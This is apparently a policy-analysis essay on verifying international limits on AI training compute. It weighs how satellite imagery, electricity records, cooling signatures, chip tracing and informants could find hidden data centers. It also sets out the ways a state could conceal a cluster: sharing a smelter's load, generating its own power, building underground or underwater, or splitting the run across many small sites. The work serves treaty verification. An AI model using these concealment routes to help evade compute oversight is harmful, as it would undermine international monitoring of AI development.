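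The totals may also leave out some facilities. State monitoring covered only about half of the announced capacity at the end of 2025, and an operator with smuggled chips has a reason not to describe its equipment accurately. The operator's electricity use would still be in the national total, but perhaps not counted as data-center use.

A change in chip supply could raise China's training capacity much faster than its electricity use. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States allowed Nvidia to export three million H200 chips to China, they would give the country more AI computing than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would raise the 1.8 million H100e in China to 4.8 million. At the H100's 1.45 kW per chip, the new chips would use about 36 TWh a year. The China Electricity Council expects computing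 to add more than 100 TWh every year until 2030, so even this increase could be mistaken for ordinary growth. The same electricity would support about 2.1 million H100e of Ascend chips or about 15 million H100e of Rubin GPUs.

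## How small an undeclared facility can be and still be found

National statistics can suggest that a country has more AI chips than it admits to, but they don't show where the chips are. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to find undeclared facilities, meaning sites that operators should have reported but didn't. A country would struggle to hide a gigawatt campus, but sites of 100, 10 or 1 MW are progressively harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings.

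### A reason to ask questions

Verification proposals generally use satellite images and electricity records to identify places that need an explanation. Inspectors then ask for one or visit. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way, using satellite images to check what states have told it about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

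*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six would use satellite images to look for hidden sites, and five would monitor electricity use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) includes both methods, along with aerial photography and short-notice inspections.

Proposals differ on how well this screening would work, and Wasil and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They list remote sensing and energy monitoring among the methods a country can use without the other side's permission, and they consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites. But they concede that coarse energy data may reveal only large violations, and that an operator could try to avoid detection by building underground or pumping the heat into a large body of water.

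Scher and Thiergart, who put more trust in tracking chips, think a state could probably hide a 5,000-chip cluster, which would use about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Baker and colleagues call satellite images a "less robust" supplement to their six main layers of verification. To find hidden data centers, they rely more on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies.

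Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the violator. Energy data that reveal only large violations are useful against a company or government that builds one big site. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that spreads a training run across twenty small sites and accepts the extra cost.

### From 100 MW to 1 MW

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that the third job fails first as the limit on computing falls. In the other two jobs, inspectors know where the chips start out, and monitoring each chip is no harder when a violation takes fewer chips.

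The table shows what inspectors would look for at each facility size. The chip capacities use the ratios given earlier for H100 servers and Rubin racks. The chiller counts assume 1.7 MW per chiller, as at the Nebius site in New Jersey. The data center counts are from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

| IT power | Capacity, H100s to Rubin GPUs | Air-cooled chillers | Comparable data centers worldwide |
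|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 69,000 to 354,000 H100e | About 60 | No count; Epoch AI tracks 99 AI sites, mostly planned for this size or more |
| 10 MW | 6,900 to 35,400 H100e | About 6 | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | 690 to 3,540 H100e | 1 | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 69 to 354 H100e | None; ordinary air-conditioning units are enough | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The range of 335 to 1,325 is a 70% confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim thought it was probably an undercount because their data lacked some corporate and Chinese sites. The estimate is also three years old. Scher and Thiergart use a single figure of about 500 from the same study. Nobody has published a count for 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten place that number between the other two.

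An inspector working from electricity records would have to consider other sites besides data centers. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power day and night. If the search extended down to 1 MW, the inspector would also have to consider hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores, and at 0.1 MW, millions of businesses in the United States alone.

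Koopmanschap and Barten base their case for images on cooling equipment. They expect a site with 10,000 H100e to need about 10 MW and to have cooling towers or a large water-cooled chiller plant on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. That would be unusual, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW they expect air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 0.1 MW the cluster fits in a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air-conditioning units that 43% of commercial buildings have.

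The argument is convincing at 1 MW and below, but weaker at 10 MW. Operators don't have to use cooling towers at any size. The Nebius site and Stargate Abilene are much larger than 10 MW and use air-cooled chillers. About six chillers could be enough for a hidden 10 MW site, and they would look much less odd than a row of towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outdoor cooling.

### Where the 10 MW floor comes from

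Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellite surveillance reliably detects facilities above 10 MW and might fail below that. Their only source for this is a program for recognising data centers that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In his tests, the program identified every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence for a minimum detectable size. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's performance could start to fall anywhere in that range. The misses also don't show that small sites are undetectable, because a program that could recognise half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

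A perfect score above 10 MW is also weaker evidence if the test included few sites. With 20 sites, for example, a program that recognised only 86% of data centers would still have a 5% chance of getting them all right.

A larger problem is that finding a data center is harder than recognising one. Clymer's program assessed sites that somebody had already identified, and none of them appears to have been deliberately hidden. Inspectors would have to search a whole country, and the Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can do this from images, even when looking for very large sites.

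Searches of public sources have missed most of the world's AI computing even when nobody was hiding it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* collected public data on more than 500 machines and estimated that they made up 10 to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's coverage has since reached an estimated 46%. The organization told 404 Media that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases.

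Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They consider facilities mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100e if nobody is hiding them. If somebody is, they say inspectors couldn't rule out facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

10 MW is a reasonable guess at the size below which an ordinary data center stops standing out to someone looking at the right image. There is almost no evidence that inspectors would be certain to find a hidden site of that size.

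### Innocent sites for every real one

Even a good screen produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the world has one hidden AI site of a given size, and inspectors screen every data center of similar size. The hit rate is the chance that the screen flags the hidden site, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites it flags. The counts below come from the previous table, and the rates are assumptions because nobody has measured them.

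| Hidden site | Innocent sites screened | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Innocent sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged per hidden site found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100 | 95% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| 10 MW, low count | 335 | 80% | 5% | 17 | 21 |
| 10 MW, high count | 1,325 | 80% | 5% | 66 | 83 |
| 1 MW, low count | 1,325 | 20% | 5% | 66 | 331 |
| 1 MW, high count | 30,000 | 20% | 5% | 1,500 | 7,500 |

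The last column averages over many such searches, including those where the screen misses the hidden site. At 10 MW with the high count, a flagged site would have about a 1% chance of being the hidden one. An inspector could reasonably ask its owner what is inside, but could not treat the flag as evidence of a violation.

A 5% false-alarm rate is probably too low at 10 MW. AI data centers can have the same chillers and generators as a bank's or a cloud company's, so the screen may not be able to tell them apart. If it flagged every data center, inspectors would have 335 to 1,325 sites to check. They could easily rule out many from company records and visit the rest over a few years. At 1 MW, the same approach could flag tens of thousands of sites, not counting other buildings that look like data centers.

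Combining two kinds of evidence greatly reduces false alarms if their errors are unrelated. Suppose inspectors check the electricity records of the 66 flagged sites with a test that catches 90% of real AI sites and wrongly flags 10% of innocent ones. About 7 innocent sites would remain, or 9 for each hidden site found, down from 83. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the two channels as independent, and a site missed by one can be caught by the other. But an innocent site can also set off both. A cold store, for example, has chillers on its roof and a flat load day and night. If half of the 66 sites had a flat load, 33 would remain, or 46 for each hidden site found.

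A violator that splits its chips among many sites gives inspectors more chances to find one. If a state spreads 100,000 H100s over twenty sites, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding any given site, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 5% per site the figure is 64%, and at 1% it is 18%. Splitting therefore lowers the risk of detection only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites grows. That could well happen between 100 MW and 6 MW, given how much the cooling equipment changes. The calculation assumes that detection at each site is independent, but a state that found a design that fooled the screen would presumably use it at all twenty sites.

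### A fixed limit fits into a smaller site each year

Better chips let an operator reach a FLOP limit at a smaller site, which is harder to spot. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a run that reaches 23% of the chips' 16-bit peak, as in the earlier example, a developer would need about 82 MW of H100s, 51 MW of GB300s or 35 MW of Rubin GPUs to finish in 90 days. The next table starts from the Rubin figure and assumes that computing per watt improves by 30 to 40% a year.

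| Year | IT power for a 90-day run | IT power for a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 MW | 12 MW |
| 2027 | 25–27 MW | 8–9 MW |
| 2028 | 18–21 MW | 6–7 MW |
| 2029 | 13–16 MW | 4–5 MW |
| 2030 | 9–12 MW | 3–4 MW |
| 2031 | 7–9 MW | 2–3 MW |

A violator with the newest chips who is willing to wait 90 days for a training run already needs only about as much power as the 10 MW floor, and would need less than that in 2027. If the violator could get the full benefit of 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin GPUs, the same run would need only about 8 MW today.

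The table doesn't apply if the agreement also controls chip production, because a violator would then have only the chips it hid at the start, and those don't become more efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly argue that if no new chips can escape monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Better algorithms would still help the violator. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite, a model that takes 82 MW of H100s today would take about 27 MW of the same chips a year later and 9 MW the year after.

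The power an undeclared facility needs depends even more on the compute limit than on the year. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both prohibit training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days takes about 820 MW of H100s or 350 MW of Rubin GPUs, which would be hard to hide. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* sets its limit at 10^25 FLOP, and a run of that size needs 8 MW or 3.5 MW. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, which needs less than 1 MW.

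That draft would also require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, according to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Sixteen H100s need about 23 kW, including their share of the networking. No satellite could distinguish them from a small office's air conditioning, so the rule would have to rely on sales records and informants. The post argues that the draft didn't do enough about illicit training spread over many small clusters.

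### Chips that nobody can account for

Sales records give a separate limit on what could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten start from data in which Epoch AI attributes 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100e to particular owners. They think further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. That is an upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but not a very useful one, because a million H100s in one place would draw about 1.45 GW and be among the easiest sites in the world to find. Spread out, they would fill about 145 sites of 10 MW.

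The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, finding large sites by their power use and the rest by customer records. The blog's author wrote some of the plan but is not listed as a co-author. The project's *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that "substantial uncertainty" remains.

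The missing 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. If China hid 1.5% of the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates are in the country, it would have about 27,000 H100e hidden, which would need about 39 MW if they were H100s or 56 MW if they were Ascends. Training one model for nine months at 23% of their 16-bit peak, they could do about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, more than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The gap is therefore tolerable if the aim is to prevent such an advantage, but not if an agreement limits training to 10^26 FLOP and the hidden chips could train together.

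### Uranium, power lines and centrifuges

American intelligence analysts faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they were trying to estimate how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Soviet plants enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. An analyst who knew how much power a plant received could estimate how much uranium it could enrich.

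*The Decryption of a Picture* (1967), a declassified article by the CIA's Henry Lowenhaupt, describes how the agency estimated the electricity supplied to secret atomic sites in the Urals, including the enrichment plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk. In 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room of the Urals power grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. With help from an engineer at an American electricity company, analysts used the diagram and other published material to work out the grid's layout, and they based their estimates on that.

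The method depended on knowing the technology inside the plant. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, while modern gas centrifuges, which separate the uranium by spinning it, take about 50. Enough highly enriched uranium for one simple bomb requires roughly 5,000 units:

Diffusion: 5,000 × 2,500 kWh = 12.5 million kWh, or 1.4 MW for a year

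Centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 kWh = 250,000 kWh, or 29 kW for a year

The Soviet Union opened a large centrifuge plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk in the early 1960s. An analyst who estimated its output from its power supply, still assuming it used diffusion, could have understated the output by as much as fifty times. Centrifuges also made electricity nearly useless as a clue to small hidden plants, since such a plant can run on 29 kW, only slightly more than 16 H100s need. An exiled opposition group publicly revealed Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz in 2002, which fits the weight that Baker and colleagues give to informants.

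Chips improve more gradually than this, and their makers publish the specifications. At 30 to 40% a year, computing per watt would take 12 to 15 years to improve fiftyfold. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, the electricity needed to train a model of a given ability would fall fiftyfold in less than three years.

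## Hiding a cluster's power draw among industrial or shared loads

A new 200 MW load would stand out on an empty site but might attract no attention at an aluminum smelter, which already has a large substation and a reason to use power day and night. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, think a violator would find it easier to disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building than to put one on the seabed, because the building's deliveries and staff would look routine.

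An inspector can still check whether the host site is doing what it claims. If a smelter or steelworks makes too little metal for the energy it uses, something else is using the power.

### Loads that could cover a cluster

The table compares sites that could share a grid connection with a cluster. The sizes are rough industry values, except those for cryptocurrency mines, which come from American data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite.

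| Host | Typical load | Daily pattern | What an inspector can compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aluminum smelter | 300 to 1,000 MW | Almost constant | Tonnes of metal and raw material |
| Electric steel furnace | 50 to 150 MW | Rises and falls with each batch, about hourly | Tonnes of steel and scrap |
| Large factory | 10 to 50 MW | Follows the shifts | Products and staff |
| Conventional data center | 10 to 100 MW | Nearly flat, slightly higher by day | Customers and servers |
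| Cryptocurrency mine | 75 MW on average, up to 500 MW | Flat, with drops when power is expensive | Mining income |
| Military base | 10 to 50 MW | Higher by day and in extreme weather | Very little |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s with ordinary cooling needs about 200 MW, several times the load of a typical factory or military base. Anyone who could read the site's meter would notice the increase. Such a cluster could make up less than half of the total load only at a large smelter, one of the biggest mines or a very large data center campus.

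A hidden cluster would be hardest to detect from outside in a conventional data center, which already has chillers, generators and server deliveries. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80% of data-center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors would have many sites to check. They would probably have to go inside to tell an AI hall from a cloud hall.

Access is the main difficulty at a military base. Scher and Thiergart point out that some data centers run classified government networks, which a state may refuse to open to foreign inspectors. Inspectors may also be unable to get the electricity records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring power requires the utility's cooperation, and a state that is breaking an agreement may control the utility.

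### A cluster beside a smelter

A smelter makes aluminum by passing a current through molten salt that contains dissolved alumina. It runs around the clock, because the salt freezes if the power stops for more than a few hours. Modern plants use about 14 MWh for each tonne of metal, so one that makes 500,000 tonnes a year needs:

500,000 t × 14 MWh = 7 million MWh a year, or an average of 799 MW

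The table adds three clusters to that load, assuming a PUE of 1.4. The middle one has enough Rubin GPUs to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days.

| Cluster | Site power | Share of the smelter's own load | Apparent energy per tonne of metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 14.0 MWh |
| 5,000 H100s | 10 MW | 1% | 14.2 MWh |
| Rubin GPUs, 35 MW of IT power | 50 MW | 6% | 14.9 MWh |
| 100,000 H100s | 200 MW | 25% | 17.5 MWh |

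Smelters commonly use between about 13 and 15.5 MWh per tonne, so an inspector who knew only the plant's energy use and output would notice the 200 MW cluster but not the 50 MW or 10 MW one. If the inspector also had several years of the plant's records, and its energy use per tonne normally varied by no more than 2%, any extra load above about 16 MW would stand out. The inspector would then notice the 50 MW cluster but still miss the 10 MW one.

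These comparisons assume that the smelter keeps making as much metal as before. If the site's total stayed at 799 MW and a cluster took 200 MW of it, the electricity records would show no change. But the plant would make about 125,000 fewer tonnes of aluminum a year and need about 240,000 fewer tonnes of alumina, since each tonne of metal takes nearly two. Ships and trains carry alumina in bulk, so an inspector can check the deliveries without relying on the operator's accounts.

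Wasil and colleagues cite a precedent for comparing energy with output, in which economists used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy consumption to argue that the growth figures were too high. The comparison is more precise for a smelter, because it makes one product and the energy needed per tonne is well known.

Cooling equipment provides a separate check for a hidden cluster. A smelter's heat mostly leaves through roof vents, so the plant doesn't need rows of chillers. At 1.7 MW per chiller, the 50 MW cluster would need about 20 of them and the 100,000 H100s about 85. Thermal images would be less helpful because the whole site is hot.

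A closed smelter may still have its grid connection, which makes the site attractive to anyone who needs power quickly. The bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas, is on the site of a former Alcoa smelter. If a site like that drew hundreds of megawatts but produced no metal, it would be easy to question.

### What remains when one kind of evidence fails

Sharing a load is one of four general possibilities that verification researchers discuss, and each weakens different evidence.

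| Possibility | Evidence that weakens | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Shared load | Grid records, substation size, thermal images | Cooling the host doesn't need, low output for the energy used, server deliveries |
| On-site generation | Utility records | Fuel supply, exhaust heat, generators |
| Underground or underwater siting | Images of buildings and cooling | Construction, heat leaving in air or water, maintenance |
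| Dispersal | The size of every physical sign | Chip purchases, and more staff and sites to find |

Koopmanschap and Barten think it is relatively straightforward to avoid power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity off the grid. They add that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own power may make private generation look normal.

On-site generators need fuel. A gas plant that converts 40% of its fuel into electricity burns 500 MW of gas to supply 200 MW, and all 500 MW ends up as heat, 2.5 times as much as the cluster alone would release. The plant would use about 1.1 million cubic metres of gas a day, which takes a substantial pipeline. Diesel for the same load would fill about 40 road tankers a day. A 10 MW load would need only two, which would look normal at many factories.

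Nuclear reactors don't need regular fuel deliveries. Scher and Thiergart mention that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts of power for a training run spread over several sites, though not easily. Naval reactors are weak support for that view, since few countries have any and rival intelligence agencies watch nuclear submarines closely.

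Wasil and colleagues also list putting the data center inside a power plant as a possible way to evade energy monitoring. Inspectors could check for this by comparing the plant's fuel use with the electricity it delivers. A 200 MW cluster in a 1 GW plant would leave a gap of 20%, but a 10 MW cluster would leave a gap of only 1%, which is probably too small to distinguish from normal variation in the plant's efficiency.

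### Underground and underwater sites

Putting a cluster underground hides the building but doesn't remove the heat. Rock conducts heat so poorly that if the walls of a cavern were 30 °C warmer than the rock ten metres behind them, each square metre would carry away only about 7.5 watts. Removing 200 MW that way would take about 27 square kilometres of wall, so the heat would have to leave in air through vents or in water. If water carried all of it and warmed by 10 °C, it would have to flow at almost 5 cubic metres a second.

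Excavation would also produce rock to truck away, although a site in an existing mine would need less digging and would have a ready explanation for the trucks. Koopmanschap and Barten say that seismic and acoustic sensors could pick up vibrations from underground compressors and fans, though damping the vibrations might defeat the sensors. The sensors have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't search a country.

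For the more extreme case of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, Teague and colleagues estimate that the chips would need 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 sealed 2 MW pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. No independently verified underwater pod reaches 2 MW. Microsoft's best-known test used 240 kW, and its servers had no GPUs.

Heat would be poor evidence in that case. In most open coastal water, currents would dilute the heat until the warming at the surface was smaller than natural variation. In calm water, Teague and colleagues calculate a rise of about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. Sound would be better evidence, but a sensor would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km of the source, inside the other country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same electrical hum.

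Construction would be much easier to detect. Teague and colleagues estimate that only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarine hulls, which require similar skills to the pods. About 60 ships can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help identify one that has stopped doing so. Ships would also return regularly for maintenance. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would be more likely to choose an underground or industrial site, which would be harder to notice during construction but might be easier to find afterwards.

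### Staff, spare parts and paperwork

A large training cluster needs people on site, whatever its power source. At the per-chip failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, 100,000 H100s would have an unexpected failure about every half hour. Software can handle some of these failures, but technicians have to replace broken parts and reseat cables, and someone has to supply the replacement parts.

Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, but say it is unclear how well these methods work. That depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Spreading a cluster across many sites makes each one less conspicuous, but more people then know about the project.

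Planning documents can also reveal a project, even when its chips are illegal to import. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation that found 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and Qinghai, in western China, whose developers expected to use more than 115,000 H100 or H200 chips, both covered by American export controls. That averages about 3,000 chips per site, or a little over 4 MW of IT power, well below the size at which satellite images are reliable.

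The documents did not explain how the developers would get the chips, and a plan to use them doesn't prove that they arrived. The developers also weren't hiding from their own government. A state that built a secret site could keep the paperwork secret too, so the case is better evidence about companies than about states.

### What hidden cryptocurrency mines show

Illicit cryptocurrency mining is the closest thing to a natural experiment in hiding a cluster's power draw. Miners run power-hungry chips day and night, and many hide their operations from the authorities in homes, shops and warehouses.

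Illegal cryptocurrency miners in Malaysia usually steal their electricity. The energy ministry told parliament in late 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had lost about 4.6 billion ringgit (roughly $1.1 billion) since 2020 to nearly 14,000 premises that mined on stolen power. The utility looks for theft by comparing the electricity that leaves a local substation with the amount its customers' meters record. Police have also used drones with thermal cameras.

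At an assumed price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the average premises took about 740 MWh, which an 84 kW load would use in a year and a 200 MW AI site in less than four hours. The Malaysian cases therefore show that a utility can find very small hidden loads when it wants to, although the utility took years to find these and did so only after large losses.

Iran licenses cryptocurrency mining but has a large illegal sector, which benefits from subsidized electricity. President Hassan Rouhani said in May 2021 that about 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed. The state electricity company has offered rewards for tips, and officials have found machines in mosques and schools, which paid little or nothing for power. The machines shared these buildings' loads, which were much smaller than a factory's.

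China banned bitcoin mining in 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates miners' locations from the internet addresses they use to connect to mining pools, the services that combine their work. It put China's share of the world total at just under half that spring, zero in July and August, and about 22% in September. The Cambridge researchers thought it likely that many miners had never stopped and had hidden their locations behind foreign connections. Bitcoin mining worldwide used roughly 10 GW at the time, so China's September share would be about 2 GW.

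Nobody knows how many mines the authorities never found. The Cambridge figures suggest that as much as half of China's mining either survived the ban or soon came back, but they don't show how many of those miners fooled local officials and how many were tolerated. The estimate also covers only the pools that shared their data.

Mining is an imperfect comparison for AI training, and some of the differences make AI harder to find. A mining machine works almost alone and needs very little data, so an operator can scatter thousands of them without losing speed. Training chips need fast links, and spreading them out requires extra computing. But Malaysian miners were also detected because they stole power, which a state-run cluster would have no reason to do.

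Anyone can estimate the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin miners from how quickly the network finds new blocks, the batches of transactions that miners compete to add. This let the Cambridge researchers calculate shares of a known total. AI training has no comparable public figure, so an inspector who found no hidden clusters would not know how many they had missed.

Miners also had to hide from their own governments, which controlled the utilities and the police. Under an international agreement, the government itself may be hiding the site. It could order the utility to ignore the load, but it would face foreign intelligence agencies with far more resources than an electricity company.

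### Could a state hide enough to matter?

Some writers think a frontier-scale site would not stay secret for long. Astral Codex Ten, describing the AI Futures Project's plan, says that most AI chips are in data centers "the size of small cities", which are hard to hide. Cankaya argues in *Are you secretly training AI?* that an operator might mask any one sign, such as power or cooling, but that several signs together make large-scale detection feasible. Cankaya calls the work a theoretical exploration, and it gives no measured detection rate.

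Scher and Thiergart are less confident, because they think a state could train across many hidden clusters of 5,000 chips. They write that if splitting a run among 20 sites made it 30% more expensive, a state that wanted to break an agreement could easily afford it. Koopmanschap and Barten are in between, as they consider hiding 100,000 H100e at one site difficult but not impossible.

The two positions make different assumptions about what the state is hiding.

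| | A frontier-scale site can't stay hidden for long | A state could hide enough to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Hundreds of megawatts or more at one site | Sites of about 6 MW, or one of 10 to 150 MW |
| Time | Years of construction and operation | One run lasting months |
| Chip supply | Inspectors can trace nearly all chips and control new production | The state already has chips that inspectors can't trace |
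| What matters | Overtaking the leading developers | Exceeding a fixed compute limit |

Whether a state could hide a cluster depends mainly on chip supply. Scher and Thiergart's claim about 5,000-chip clusters applies only if the state has "the chips to begin with". The AI Futures Project's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips depends on records tracing chips from seller to user, and those records are most likely to be false for smuggled chips.

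Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI is uncertain how much smuggling went undetected and how many of the diverted chips reached China. Many of the chips are presumably in ordinary commercial data centers, where inspectors could identify the owners. If one tenth of the median stayed hidden and those chips were all H100s, the 66,000 chips would need about 96 MW of IT power. They would do about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months of training one model at 23% of their 16-bit peak, or roughly 70% of the estimate for Grok 4.

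At a single site, those chips would draw as much power as a medium-sized steel furnace and would need about 56 chillers. A smelter's electricity records might hide the power draw, but its cooling equipment would not hide that many chillers. Split among 13 sites of 5,000 chips, they would be much harder to find, but would lose perhaps two fifths of their effective computing because distributed training is less efficient. Either way, the training run could exceed a limit of 10^26 FLOP.

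The longer a violator hides a cluster, the more likely it is to be detected, but an agreement can deter violations even if detection isn't certain. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, borrows from cryptography the idea that a party that wants to stay covert will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the harm it would suffer if caught is high enough. A fairly small chance of detection might therefore deter a state that expected severe penalties.

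Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden site has a 2% chance of exposure each month, from a defector, a satellite image or a suspicious delivery. A nine-month training run would have a 17% chance of exposure. If the site also took two years to build, the chance would be 49%, and over ten years it would be 91%. Most of the risk to a single run therefore comes from construction. Teague and colleagues make the same point about seabed cables: if a state finished the work before monitoring began, inspectors would have missed the period when the site was easiest to find.
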